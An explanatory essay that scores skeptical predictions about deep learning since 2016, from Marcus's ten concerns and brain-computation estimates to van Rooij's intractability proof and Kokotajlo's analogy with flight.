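# How Skeptical Arguments About Deep Learning Have Fared Since 2016

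## What did skeptics of deep learning claim, and how can the claims be scored?

Deep learning is a way of building artificial intelligence (AI) by training neural networks with many layers. A computer gradually adjusts the strengths of the connections in the network until the network makes few errors on a body of data. The idea is decades old, but it took over the field after 2012, when a deep network nearly halved the best previous error rate on a hard test of recognizing objects in photographs. By 2016, phones and web services were using it. From about that time, a number of scientists argued that deep learning would stall well short of human ability. Some pointed to the complexity of the brain, some to the differences between artificial and living networks, and some to things they thought the method lacked, such as symbols, causal models or common sense. Here, a skeptic is someone who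 doubts what deep learning can achieve. Whether AI is dangerous is a separate question, on which skeptics disagree.

AI has since gone from labelling photographs to proving theorems, so there is plenty of evidence to check these claims against. Checking them fairly is hard because the skeptics did not all claim the same thing, and many hedged.

### How a neural network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. The first layer receives numbers that represent an input, such as the pixels of an image. Each unit multiplies each incoming signal by the strength of the connection that carried it, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum and passes the outcome to the next layer. The last layer's output represents the network's answer.

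Take images of handwritten digits, each with a label that gives the right answer. At the start the connection strengths are random, and the answers are worthless. The computer feeds in an image of a 2 and measures how far the output is from "2"; call that distance the error, E. An algorithm called backpropagation then works back through the layers and finds, for every connection, how much E would change if that connection were slightly stronger. Each strength w takes a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

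w ← w − η · (∂E/∂w)

The term ∂E/∂w is the rate at which the error changes with the strength w, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. After many rounds the network gets nearly all the images right, even though nobody has given it a rule for recognizing a 2. It usually gets new images right too, as long as they resemble the old ones.

A large language model is a neural network that learned to predict text. In pre-training, the first stage, the network predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous amount of writing. The text itself contains the right answers, so nobody needs to label anything. Developers then usually train the model further on examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalizes others. A reasoning model gets more reinforcement learning, much of it on mathematics and programming problems whose answers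 a computer can check, and it writes out a long chain of working before it answers. Much of the argument between skeptics and their opponents has been about how much a network can learn about the world by predicting the next word.

### What deep learning could do in 2016

In 2016, reasoning models did not exist, language models were weak, and deep learning's successes were mostly in perception and games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) credited deep networks with near-human scores on some object-recognition tests, the best speech recognition then available, and human or superhuman play on many simple video games, learned from only the screen and the score. In the same year AlphaGo, which combined deep networks with a search through possible moves, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players of the board game Go. Lake and his colleagues,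 mostly cognitive scientists, wrote that people were still better at learning concepts, making sense of scenes, and acquiring and understanding language. Creativity, common sense and general-purpose reasoning remained hard even to describe in computational terms.

The successes were also brittle, and the psychologist Gary Marcus (2018) collected examples in *Deep Learning*. A network that had mastered the brick-breaking game Breakout failed when researchers at the company Vicarious moved the paddle to a different height or put a wall across the middle of the screen. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about short passages. Adding one irrelevant sentence to each passage reduced the models' average accuracy from 75% to 36%.

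These claims accurately described the systems of the day. The dispute is over what anyone could infer from those descriptions about later systems.

### Three families of argument

The brain-complexity argument holds that the brain is so complex that matching its abilities is impossible or very distant. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves made a well-known version of it in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), a reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected machines to surpass human intelligence by 2045. They argued that a "complexity brake" slows progress, because the deeper scientists go into a natural system, the more specialized knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They thought nobody could write the software for such machines without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.

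The research group AI Impacts examined the argument premise by premise in *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015). It reads the argument as considering three ways to get the software: understand the brain in detail, copy a brain, or make something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves's argument requires all three to be unlikely by 2045. Deep learning is a from-scratch route, so the argument applies to it only on the further premise that AI research runs into the same brake. AI Impacts found too little support in the article to judge the premises about speed. It is hard to say whether the work will be finished by a given year if all one knows is that progress is slow and much remains to be done.

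The biological-difference argument holds that neural networks will not match what brains do because they differ from brains in some respect. For example, Maciej Świechowski noted in *Deep Learning and Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) that deep networks need huge amounts of training data, whereas children can recognize a cat without having seen a great many. He argued that this need "conflicts with the nature of AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can learn and perform any intellectual task that people can). He limited his case to deep networks "as of the current state", which matters a good deal for scoring it.

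According to the missing-ingredient argument, human-level ability requires something that deep learning lacks and will not learn. Marcus's paper is the standard statement of this argument. He writes that deep learning "must be supplemented by other techniques" to reach AGI, above all symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to variables and structured expressions, as algebra and ordinary computer programs do.

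People often cite Lake and colleagues for the same argument, since they too proposed ingredients, including causal models. But they limited their thesis to AI that tries to emulate human cognition or draw inspiration from it. They called engineering that ignores human cognition "a perfectly reasonable and useful approach" and wrote that their article had "little pertinence" to it. They also allowed that future networks might acquire some of the ingredients from experience. So if a language model does well on some task without any deliberate imitation of human thought, that does not refute them, though it may refute someone who borrowed their list and dropped the limit.

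### Marcus's ten concerns

Marcus's paper deserves a closer look, because it is the nearest thing to a checklist that the skeptics produced. Its ten concerns about deep learning are these:

1. It is hungry for data, and learns from thousands or millions of examples what people learn from a few.
2. It is shallow, and carries little over to situations that differ from its training.
3. It has no natural way to deal with hierarchy, such as a clause inside another clause.
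4. It struggles with open-ended inference, where the answer goes beyond what a text states.
5. It is not transparent enough for people to see why it gave an answer.
6. It does not combine well with prior knowledge, such as the known laws of physics.
7. It cannot inherently tell causation from correlation.
8. It presumes a largely stable world.
9. It works well as an approximation, but people often cannot fully trust its answers.
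10. It is difficult to engineer with, since nobody can guarantee how it will behave on new data.

Nine of the ten headings contain the words "thus far". The exception is the eighth, where Marcus wrote that the presumption of stability "may be problematic". Read strictly, most of the list describes only the state of the art around the start of 2018, so later developments cannot refute it.

Marcus also drew a conclusion about what general intelligence will require, and his main reason for it goes back to a 1997 experiment. He trained small networks to return whatever number they were given, f(x) = x. He wrote the numbers in binary and used only even ones for training. The networks handled some even numbers they had never seen but failed on all the odd ones. Given 15 (1111 in binary), for instance, they returned 14 (1110). Every number in the training set ended in 0, so the last output unit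 had never had to switch on. Marcus took it to be a general fact that networks that learn by backpropagation can fill in between the examples they know but cannot go beyond them. He saw many of the problems in his paper as extensions of this one, including the need for large amounts of data, the ease with which networks are fooled, and the trouble they have with open-ended inference and with transfer to new situations. He wrote that there was as yet "no general solution within deep learning".

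Two further passages make Marcus's position easier to refute than the list suggests. He considered training without labels, for example by having a network predict the next frame of a video, and saw "no advance there towards open-ended inference". Large language models came from applying the same idea to text. He also granted that with infinite data and computation there might be little need for any other technique. He immediately added that data are never infinite, but the concession makes part of his argument depend on how much data and computation would be enough.

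### How strong is the claim?

Much confusion in this debate comes from treating claims of very different strength as if they were the same. The strongest are claims of impossibility. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, for example, the entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith call AI systems more powerful than humans "impossible". No amount of waiting can prove this claim, though one working system would disprove it.

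Marcus's 2018 claim is weaker. He thought AGI was possible, and wanted it, but didn't think deep learning alone could achieve it. To refute a claim that a task can't be done without ingredient X, someone has to show both that a machine does the task and that it lacks X, and people can argue for years about whether it lacks X.

Other skeptical claims came with a date. Allen and Greaves thought a singularity might well come one day, but not on Kurzweil's schedule. Marcus's 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, listed five things that AI would still be unable to do in 2029. A dated claim can be proved wrong early if someone builds the system before the date, but it can be confirmed only after the date has passed.

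The mildest claim is that a system can do the task but not dependably. Marcus's ninth concern is of this kind. It is about reliability, meaning how often and under what conditions a system gets things right, whereas the other claims are about capability, meaning whether it can do the task at all. A single good demonstration can refute the claim that a system will never do a task, but not the claim that it does the task unreliably. Similarly, one silly mistake by a chatbot is little evidence of what it is capable of. The same author often moves between stronger and weaker claims within a page, and so do his critics when they quote him.

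### An audit from 2014

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) set a precedent for checking such predictions in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*. They counted as a prediction any statement about future AI that facts could refute, including statements that something is impossible. When an argument was too philosophical to contain a prediction, they tried to extract one. For instance, the philosopher John Lucas held that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's about the limits of formal systems rules out AI. That claim can't be tested as it stands, but the intuition behind it yields the testable prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AIs. They then asked what each prediction rested on (a model, a comparison with similar cases, a philosophical argument, or somebody's judgement) and which assumptions it left unstated.

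Their most relevant case is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who wrote a combative paper, *Alchemy and AI*, for the RAND Corporation in 1965. Dreyfus predicted that the optimism of the time would fade, as it had before. He stressed that human language is ambiguous and that people rely heavily on context and unconscious processes. Armstrong and colleagues called these predictions "astoundingly prescient" and thought he was often right for the right reasons. But he took them too far, suggesting that computers might be near their limit, in which case nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines, and researchers would eventually have to consider "non-digital automata". By 2014 digital computers had surpassed every human at chess and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

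In 1965 there were good reasons to ignore him, because he was an outsider who contradicted the experts with little to back him but his own judgement. The experts were badly wrong about how quickly the field would progress, though they seemed much safer to trust. The scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth summer workshop, which gave the field its name, had designed computers and founded information theory. They thought a small group could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as getting machines to use language.

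Armstrong and colleagues also used a collection of 257 predictions from 1950 to 2012, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Excluding dates beyond 2100, the standard deviation was 26 years for experts' dates and 27 for non-experts', and more than a third of all the predictions put AI between 15 and 25 years away. They also split the forecasts for 2009 in Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and had nine volunteers judge them. The volunteers found 42% true or weakly true, which Armstrong's team thought impressive for such specific predictions. In assessments that Kurzweil himself had commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

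Armstrong and colleagues concluded that all the predictors were overconfident, that predictions from explicit models did better than expert intuition, and that it is very hard to tell at the time which predictor to trust. Five cases, picked because they were famous, are weak evidence for the first two conclusions. The third seems safer, since one striking reversal is enough to support it. Dreyfus's score has also changed since then. He was right that ambiguous language would be hard for the methods of 1965, and it still is. But Armstrong and colleagues summarize him as saying that computers could not deal with it, a claim that looked respectable in 2014 and no longer does, because language models now routinely handle ambiguous sentences.

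They also distinguished goals that take only "grind", meaning work and resources, from goals that take insight. People can forecast the first kind fairly well, but nobody can say when an insight will come. Their example of a problem that needs insight was the Riemann hypothesis, which had by then gone unsolved for a century and a half. Skeptics who say deep learning is missing an ingredient are in effect saying that scaling (more size, data and computation) is grind and that AGI needs insight.

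### Rules for scoring

Scoring should start from the author's words as first published. Armstrong and colleagues did this with Dreyfus, who later said he had never called AI achievements impossible. The same rule applies to smaller changes. In a 2022 letter, Marcus offered Elon Musk a bet that AI would not manage three of the five tasks in 2029. In June 2024 he added that a single system must do all three. He may well have meant this all along, since the subject was general intelligence, but a scorer should note that he added the condition two years later.

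If a skeptic named a test in advance, the scorer should use that test. If not, the scorer has to find the most reasonable version of the claim that facts could refute, without overstating an opponent's claim or understating an ally's. A verdict reached this way deserves less weight than one based on the skeptic's own test.

"Without X" needs a fixed definition, or either side can change its meaning after the fact. A workable definition is that a system does a task without X if nobody designed X into the network and no separate program supplies X while the system works. A network that learns X from its training data counts as "without", because skeptics who make the missing-ingredient argument claim that it won't learn X that way. A language model that writes a program and runs it to get the answer counts as "with", and the skeptic gets some credit. The case is less clear when a program only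 grades answers during training. This definition counts that as "without" because the trained network works alone, though a skeptic could reasonably object.

Each claim gets one of five verdicts. A claim has failed if events contradict it. It has held if its test or its date has come and the author was right. A warning about how systems behave has held if the behavior persists as of December 2026. A claim has partly held if some of it was right and some wrong. It is open if the evidence does not yet settle it, and too vague to score if its words would fit almost any outcome.

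The best-known sentence in Marcus's 2018 paper, that "deep learning may well be approaching a wall", is too vague to score as written. It gives no date, no measure of progress, and no description of what a wall would look like, and "may well" is compatible with either outcome. One can reconstruct a more specific version, for instance that progress on the ten concerns would slow markedly within a few years unless researchers added other techniques. That version is worth testing, but it is a reconstruction. A remark by François Chollet, then at Google, which Marcus put at the head of the same paper, can be scored because it names fields and years. Chollet wrote in December 2017 that for most problems where deep learning had made a transformative difference, such as vision and speech, "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017".

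The 2022 letter is much easier to score because it names a task and a date. Marcus predicted that an AI given a novel in 2029 would still not "reliably answer questions" about the story, the characters and what drives or divides them, with answers that go beyond the literal text. Nobody has said how many right answers make a system reliable, or who picks the questions. *By 2029, will any AI be able to read a novel*, a prediction-market question on the claim, uses the end of 2029 as the deadline because it was unclear whether Marcus meant the start or the end. A system might also do well on a famous novel by repeating what critics have written about it, so in a later list of ten tasks Marcus required that the novel be new and that the system not read reviews. The claim can still be scored. As of December 2026, it has failed if a system already answers such questions reliably about novels it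 has not met before. Otherwise it is open, and it cannot be marked as held because 2029 has not come.

### How far a result should move opinion

The likelihood ratio measures how much a piece of evidence should change someone's mind, which a list of verdicts does not. It is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival hypothesis is true. Multiplying the odds someone gave the hypothesis beforehand by this ratio gives the updated odds.

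Suppose you think it equally likely that deep learning needs built-in symbols to reach human-level reasoning (S) and that it does not (N). In 2018, a network fails a reasoning test. If S is true, the chance of failure was, say, 95%. If N is true, it was still perhaps 80%, because young technologies fail at most things. The likelihood ratio is 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.2, so the odds go from 1:1 to 1.2:1 and your confidence in S rises from 50% to about 54%.

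If the network instead passes with no symbols built in, your confidence in S drops from 50% to 20%, because the chance of that was 5% under S and 20% under N, a ratio of 1 to 4. The numbers are invented, but the imbalance between the effects of a pass and a failure does not depend much on them. As long as both sides expected the systems of the day to fail, each failure was weak evidence for the skeptics, while a success that only one side expected counts for far more. Collecting many failures in a paper did little to change this, especially since failures of the same few systems are not independent.

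## Did the complexity of the brain put human-level ability out of reach?

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, joined by many trillions of chemically intricate connections called synapses. Skeptics are right about this complexity, but inferring a limit on machines from it is problematic. They have based that inference on how slowly brain science moves, how much arithmetic a brain seems to do, the mathematics of complex systems, and a theorem about learning.

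### The complexity brake

Allen and Greaves's argument depends on the premise that a science of cognition has to come before the software. In a passage reproduced in *Existential risk from AI*, they wrote that neuroscience advances through "unpredictable flashes of insight" and can't be hurried to meet a schedule. By their argument, both the understanding and the software would come too late for Kurzweil's date of 2045.

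Kurzweil replied in *MIT Technology Review*, the magazine that had published them. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a blog post, collects extracts from both sides. Kurzweil disputed the idea that every structure and circuit in the brain is unique. He argued that such a design would require hundreds of trillions of bytes, whereas the genome contains only tens of millions of bytes of design information. He concluded that the brain must form its roughly 100 trillion connections by repeating a modest number of patterns many times. Experience adds much more information, but it can do the same for an AI system.

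This is a good reply, but it only suggests that the recipe for a brain-like learner could be fairly short, and a short recipe can still be very hard to find. Kurzweil also conceded more than he needed to, since he still expected researchers to work out how neurons and groups of neurons process information and to use what they found to build AI.

*The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (Cannon, 2011) answered more directly that nobody has to understand the brain at all. Cannon had scanning in mind, since a good enough scan would let people simulate a system without understanding it. Nobody has done that with a human brain. Instead, developers wrote a learning procedure based on backpropagation, which doesn't require a theory of how people think, and ran it on a great deal of data. The result was software that no person had written and that its makers only partly understand.

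The premise has failed for every ability that deep learning has reached so far, including conversation, programming and proving new theorems. The conclusion about 2045 is still open. The brake may well be real in neuroscience, where progress is still slow, but it turned out not to hold back AI. That was hard to see in 2011. The blogger who collected the extracts thought Allen had the more realistic view. He warned that imitating networks of neurons to some level of fidelity, then vastly expanding the model until it reached human-level intelligence, was "a dead end trap" that would waste billions of dollars. He was writing about brain simulation, but his description also roughly fits what worked in deep learning, which was to imitate neurons loosely and make the models much bigger.

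### How much arithmetic does a brain do?

Tim Dettmers, a deep-learning researcher, made a more quantitative case in a 2015 blog post. He thought deep learning was the most promising route to strong AI, though not sufficient as it stood. His doubts were about hardware, and his argument started with a single neuron.

When a neuron fires, it releases chemicals that cross the synapse and bind to receptors on the next cell. The amount released, combined with the number of receptors, acts much like the strength of a connection in an artificial network. Charge then builds up along the receiving cell's dendrites, the branching fibres where most of the synapses sit. A branch can produce its own electrical spike, and experiments around 2013 had suggested that these spikes process information. Finally, the charge reaches the cell body, which may fire. Dettmers argued that a neuron, with its dendrites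 included, is more like a small image-recognition network than like a single unit in one.

To get from there to the whole brain he multiplied:

86 billion neurons × 200 updates per second × (10,000 synapses × 5 time steps) × (5 branches × 50 dendrites × 5 time steps) ≈ 1.075 × 10²¹

The result is in arithmetic operations per second (FLOP/s) and comes to about 12.5 billion per neuron. A common shortcut, which Dettmers attributed to Kurzweil, multiplies only the number of neurons, the synapses per neuron and the firing rate. With the same inputs, it gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, so the dendrites and time steps account for a factor of 6,250. Dettmers considered even his larger estimate a minimum because it left out gene regulation, most protein chemistry and the brain's non-neuronal cells.

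The fastest supercomputer of the day reached 0.58 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on a benchmark meant to reflect practical work. Closing the gap would take 21 doublings. Computers would do so by 2037 if speed doubled about once a year, by 2053 if it doubled every 1.8 years, and by 2078 if it doubled every three years. Dettmers favoured the slower estimates because the links between processors were improving slowly and the parts of a chip would soon be only a few atoms across. He concluded that a technological singularity was unlikely this century. By 2021 he expected hardware to reach its physical limits within a couple of years, after which "our models will not improve much further", and he came to believe that AGI was physically impossible on classical computers. He returned to the limits of hardware in a December 2025 essay.

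### What the estimate counts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2021 that Dettmers's formula overcounts the brain's computation. The formula pairs every synapse on a neuron with every branch of that neuron, although each synapse sits on only one branch. It would be more natural to calculate each synapse's contribution and then add up the results branch by branch, which takes about 10,000 + 250 steps instead of 10,000 × 250. The formula also pairs five past moments of the synapse with five past moments of the branch, when a simulation could keep a running record of the neuron's state. Most synapses are also silent most of the time, which lowers the total further. Together, Byrnes's corrections reduce it about 50,000-fold. He asked readers not to treat the result as his own estimate of the brain's computation, since he was only arguing against the 10²¹ figure.

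Byrnes also argued that, even if the multiplication were right, the computation needed to simulate a neuron is different from the useful computation the neuron performs. Simulating the currents inside a pocket calculator's transistor takes thousands of operations for each moment, but the transistor serves the calculator only as an on-off switch. Much of a neuron's chemistry may likewise be how biology carries out a simpler function. As a suggestive example, he pointed to a proposal that dendritic spikes in the cortex compute little more than combinations of AND and OR.

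Dettmers had anticipated this. He called it "rather arrogant" to expect better algorithms than the brain's when nobody knows how the brain learns, and he argued that evolution must have tuned an organ that uses so much energy very tightly. He saw some truth in the comparison with aeroplanes, which fly without copying birds, but asked where one should draw the line. He also complained that nobody could refute the claim that better algorithms exist, since "we can only prove it when we achieve it". That seems fair, and it means that achievements count as evidence for the claim.

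The best experimental support for the view that single neurons are complex came later, in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London fed random signals to a detailed computer model of one neuron from a rat's cortex and recorded when it fired. They then trained artificial networks to predict the firing, millisecond by millisecond, from the same signals. A good match required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed one kind of receptor from the simulated neuron, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

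Neurons in a brain and units in an artificial network are clearly not equivalent, so comparing their numbers can mislead. But the experiment measured how hard it is for one kind of network to copy everything a simulated cell does in response to random input. It did not measure how much of that behavior the brain uses, or find the copy that needs the least computation. Aaron Spieler and colleagues later designed a model whose structure is closer to a neuron's, and it matched the same simulated cell with fewer than ten thousand adjustable parameters, where the original network had needed millions. Running a network of the original size in place of every neuron would take about 10²¹ FLOP/s, the same as Dettmers's figure. If computation falls in proportion to the number of parameters, the newer model reduces that to around 10¹⁸.

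Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compared several ways of making the estimate. Most of the estimates fell between 10¹² and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software, and put the chance that it takes more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The range is wide because nobody knows the answer, but it shows that Dettmers had taken a number from the high end and called it a minimum.

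### What the models use

The leading developers do not publish how much computation their 2026 models need, but a generous estimate is enough here. To produce each word or piece of a word, a language model performs about two operations for every connection it uses. Suppose a model uses a trillion connections at a time, far more than the best-known open models of 2025 did, and produces 100 of these words or pieces a second. It would then perform 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a fifth of Carlsmith's central figure and one five-millionth of Dettmers's. A thousand such models working together would still perform only one five-thousandth of Dettmers's 10²¹ FLOP/s.

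Training takes far more computation. The research group Epoch AI estimated that one of the largest runs of 2025, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The table shows how long that many operations would run a brain, under three assumptions about how many operations per second a brain needs.

| If a brain needs | Thirty years of brain activity take | Grok 4's training equals |
|---|---|---|
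| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 10²⁴ operations | about 16,000 years of brain activity |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | 10²⁷ operations | about 16 years |
| 10²¹ FLOP/s | 10³⁰ operations | about 6 days |

If the brain performs 10²¹ operations per second, as Dettmers estimated, then training a model like this took less computation than a brain performs in a week. Even if the models of 2026 were trained with a hundred times as much, that would equal only about 19 months of brain computation. Yet they write large programs and prove new theorems. So either those abilities need far less computation than a brain uses, or the brain uses far less than Dettmers estimated. Either possibility weakens the argument that the brain's complexity puts human-level ability out of reach.

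Dettmers's hardware forecast was more accurate than this suggests. On the benchmark he chose, the fastest machine of mid-2025, El Capitan, reached about 17 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. That is a 30-fold gain in ten years, or one doubling every two years, which is within the range he considered. But AI developers had stopped depending on that kind of speed and instead bought chips that do low-precision arithmetic very fast. A single high-end chip from 2022 performs about 10¹⁵ such operations per second. Dettmers had also expected deep learning to run less efficiently than his benchmark did, but large training runs often reach a third or more of a chip's theoretical speed.

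The claim that human-level ability takes 10²¹ FLOP/s has failed for the abilities that models now have, and the 2021 claim that models would not improve much further has failed outright. It is still unclear how much computation a faithful simulation of a brain would need, and whether the prediction about the century will hold. The brain may use the rest of its computation for things that language models do badly or not at all, such as running a body or learning from very little experience, but then the estimate would be a barrier only to those things.

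### Minds as systems that mathematics cannot model

Landgrebe and Smith argue, in a book first published in 2022, that more hardware would not give machines human-level intelligence. They describe human intelligence as a capacity of the brain and nervous system, which together form a complex system in roughly the sense that the weather is one. The parts of such a system affect one another in ways that keep changing, and its past behavior is not a representative sample of its future behavior. They say that equations cannot capture such a system, and that a learning algorithm can't either, because no set of training data would be adequate. Since a computer can run only what mathematics can express, they conclude that a machine with general human-level intelligence is impossible.

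*Routledge publishes book by Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe*, an announcement from Smith's own university, the University at Buffalo, compares the goal of human-level ability to a perpetual motion machine. In it, Smith says that getting past the barrier would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus.

The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it looks. Nobody has ever seen a perpetual motion machine, but there are eight billion people, all of them physical systems with human intelligence. Physicists also have a law that rules out perpetual motion in every engine. Landgrebe and Smith have nothing so general, because they do not show how accurate a model must be before it can hold a conversation or plan a project. Forecasters cannot say what the weather will be on a given day next year, but they can simulate realistic weather. Similarly, an intelligent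 machine has to behave well enough in the situations it meets, but it doesn't have to predict what one particular brain would have done, which people can't do either.

Landgrebe and Smith also made a testable prediction in their 2019 paper *There Is No General AI*. They argued that for mathematical reasons nobody could program a machine to master the variety of human dialogue, so machines could not pass the Turing test, in which a judge has to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran the test with five-minute conversations, in which each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, instructed to play a particular character, as the human 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, and a stricter test might still have exposed the model. But language models now hold long conversations on almost any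 subject, so the prediction about dialogue has failed. The claim about machines more intelligent than people has not been disproved, but it has much less support than before.

### A proof about learning

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claimed to prove formally that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". No other skeptic had offered a formal proof. A problem is intractable if the work needed to solve it grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic computer could solve large cases.

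They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can draw examples of human behavior at will, each a pair consisting of a situation and what a person did in it. From these she must find a program of limited length that does a little better than guessing:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

Here A is the program, s is a situation, B is the set of all possible behaviors, B_s contains the behaviors that would be human-like in s, and ε is a small margin. The fraction is the chance that a random guess would be human-like. This is a very low standard, but according to the paper's "Ingenia Theorem", even this is intractable.

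The proof works by reduction, which means showing that a solution to this problem would also solve another one that computer scientists already believe can't be solved efficiently. In that other problem, you are given strings of bits, each with a yes-or-no answer, and you have to determine whether some short program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. One of the two is guaranteed to be true. Suppose Dr. Ingenia has an efficient method. You could give it the strings and check whether the program it finds does noticeably better than a coin toss. If it does, a perfect program exists, and if it doesn't, none does. Her method would therefore solve the other problem efficiently, so no such method can exist.

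Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof changes the source of its examples. They come from human behavior when the problem is introduced, but in the reduction they can come from any source a computer can sample from efficiently. A method might learn human behavior very well and still fail on the reduction's strings of bits, in which case there is no contradiction. Human behavior has a great deal of structure. A person's chess moves follow the rules of chess, for example, whereas an arbitrary source might produce its answers with a cryptographic function designed to be impossible to reverse.

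Guerzhoy also shows that the argument proves too much. Replacing "human-like behavior" with "the right labels for the photographs in ImageNet" leaves the mathematics unchanged, so learning to label those photographs would also be intractable, but networks have done it since 2012. The argument would apply equally to sorting dark images from bright ones. A problem can be intractable in general while particular cases are easy, so the proof would have to show that human behavior is not one of the easy cases.

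One possible repair he considers is that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results nobody could learn to predict. But human working memory is small, and people use pen and paper for anything complicated. Learning may become much easier if the examples include the written steps, and the task may no longer be a natural one if they don't. He does not claim that human behavior is tractable to learn, since nobody has proved it.

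*Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) describes the theorem as a proof that, under standard assumptions, such learners cannot learn some efficiently sampled functions. Computer scientists have known roughly this since the 1980s. Guerzhoy also argues from evolution that if it were intractable for any physical process to produce beings with human-level language, either a central conjecture of computer science would be false or something exponentially unlikely would have happened on Earth.

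Van Rooij had pointed out before Guerzhoy's critique appeared that the proof allows only sources of examples that a computer can sample efficiently. This is the nearest thing to an answer to the critique. Guerzhoy replies that it still includes countless sources that look nothing like human behavior. A more recent paper by van Rooij and Guest, in *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, restates the theorem without addressing the objection. They write that the sun will die out before anyone creates AGI by machine learning, although they allow that a system may mimic people on "well-circumscribed tasks".

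In the press text carried by ScienceBlog's *Team claims human-level AI is impossible — ever*, van Rooij went further and called human-level AGI "impossible". Even a sound version of the theorem would not show that, because results of this type describe how the work grows as problems get larger, not what can be done at a fixed size. Whether machine learning can do everything people do is therefore open, and the theorem doesn't favor either answer. Van Rooij and Guest also rely on the theorem when they call today's systems "decoys" that cannot reliably come close to human cognition. Without the theorem, that claim needs evidence from tests of the systems themselves.

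## Did machines need to learn and work the way brains do?

Deep networks differ from brains in ways that have little to do with the amount of computation. They learn by backpropagation, whereas synapses seem to adjust using local signals. They use far more data and energy, they start with little of the structure that a newborn's brain has, and most of them have no body. Skeptics pointed to all five differences, and all five remain in the language models of 2026. The scores depend on whether a difference made some ability unattainable or only increased the resources needed to attain it.

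### Birds, brains and planes

Daniel Kokotajlo (2021), in *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, attacked this whole family of arguments at once. He was writing about transformative AI, which means AI that would change the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Many people thought it must be far off because brains have important properties that nobody knows how to reproduce. His reply goes roughly like this:

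1. Suppose a simple neural network could match the brain if it were ten times the size and trained for ten times as long.
2. Evolution would still have produced the brain that people have, which is complex, efficient and mysterious.
3. Evolution would also have produced such a brain if no simple network could match it.
4. So the brain's complexity, efficiency and mystery are almost no evidence about whether a simple network could match it.

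The second premise needs the most support, and Kokotajlo offers five reasons for it. Evolved creatures tend to be hard to understand even when a simple machine could do the same job. A brain ten times bigger would burn ten times the energy and make birth even harder, so shortcuts that keep it small are very useful. A childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, which favors instinct over learning. Evolution already tests millions of individuals over millions of generations, so finding optimizations requires almost nothing extra. Finally, an animal with a capable but blank brain might have no interest in reproducing, so much of the brain's complexity may serve to give it the right goals rather than add to its abilities.

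The same point can be expressed as a likelihood ratio. Say the chance of finding a complex and mysterious brain is 99% if human-level AI is very hard, and 97% if a big, simple network would be enough. The ratio is about 1.02, so someone who was 50% confident that human-level AI is very hard would become 50.5% confident. Any pair of numbers close to 100% gives much the same result.

This argument seems right, but it only supports the idea that a simple network that is bigger than a brain or trains for longer could match it. If a simple network of the same size and with the same experience did equally well, evolution would have been less likely to produce anything complicated. So the brain's complexity is some evidence that a simple substitute will have to be bigger or train for longer.

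### What the history of flight adds

Kokotajlo also made a positive case, using aircraft as an analogy. In the 1890s a skeptic could have listed many things birds did that no machine reproduced, such as flapping, soaring for miles without a wingbeat, and steering through gusts. An optimist could have answered that the power an engine delivers for its weight was what mattered, and that flight would come soon after engines matched the muscles of birds. Kokotajlo guessed this before his research assistant, Amogh Nanjajjar, collected figures on historical engines. In those figures, power-to-weight ratios rose over time, and powered flight arrived at about the time engines caught up with bird muscle. The Wright brothers' 1903 engine gave about 12 horsepower and weighed roughly 80 kg, a little over 100 watts per kilogram.

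The data are patchy. Nanjajjar could not find the weight or power of many engines, most of the steam figures include the weight of the rest of the locomotive, and the figure for birds comes from one species. Insight clearly mattered too. The engine in Samuel Langley's rival aircraft had much more power for its weight than the Wrights', but the aircraft crashed into the Potomac nine days before they flew. Kokotajlo thinks insight determined who invented the aeroplane but not in which decade, and Langley's failure fits that quite well.

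He drew a similar lesson for AI. A working design becomes easier to find when models can be larger and trained more, though enlarging a design that doesn't work won't necessarily make it work. He illustrated this with a crude craft that had rotors and a low center of gravity, but the example was wrong because a low center of gravity does not stabilize such a machine. He later admitted the mistake and stood by the general point.

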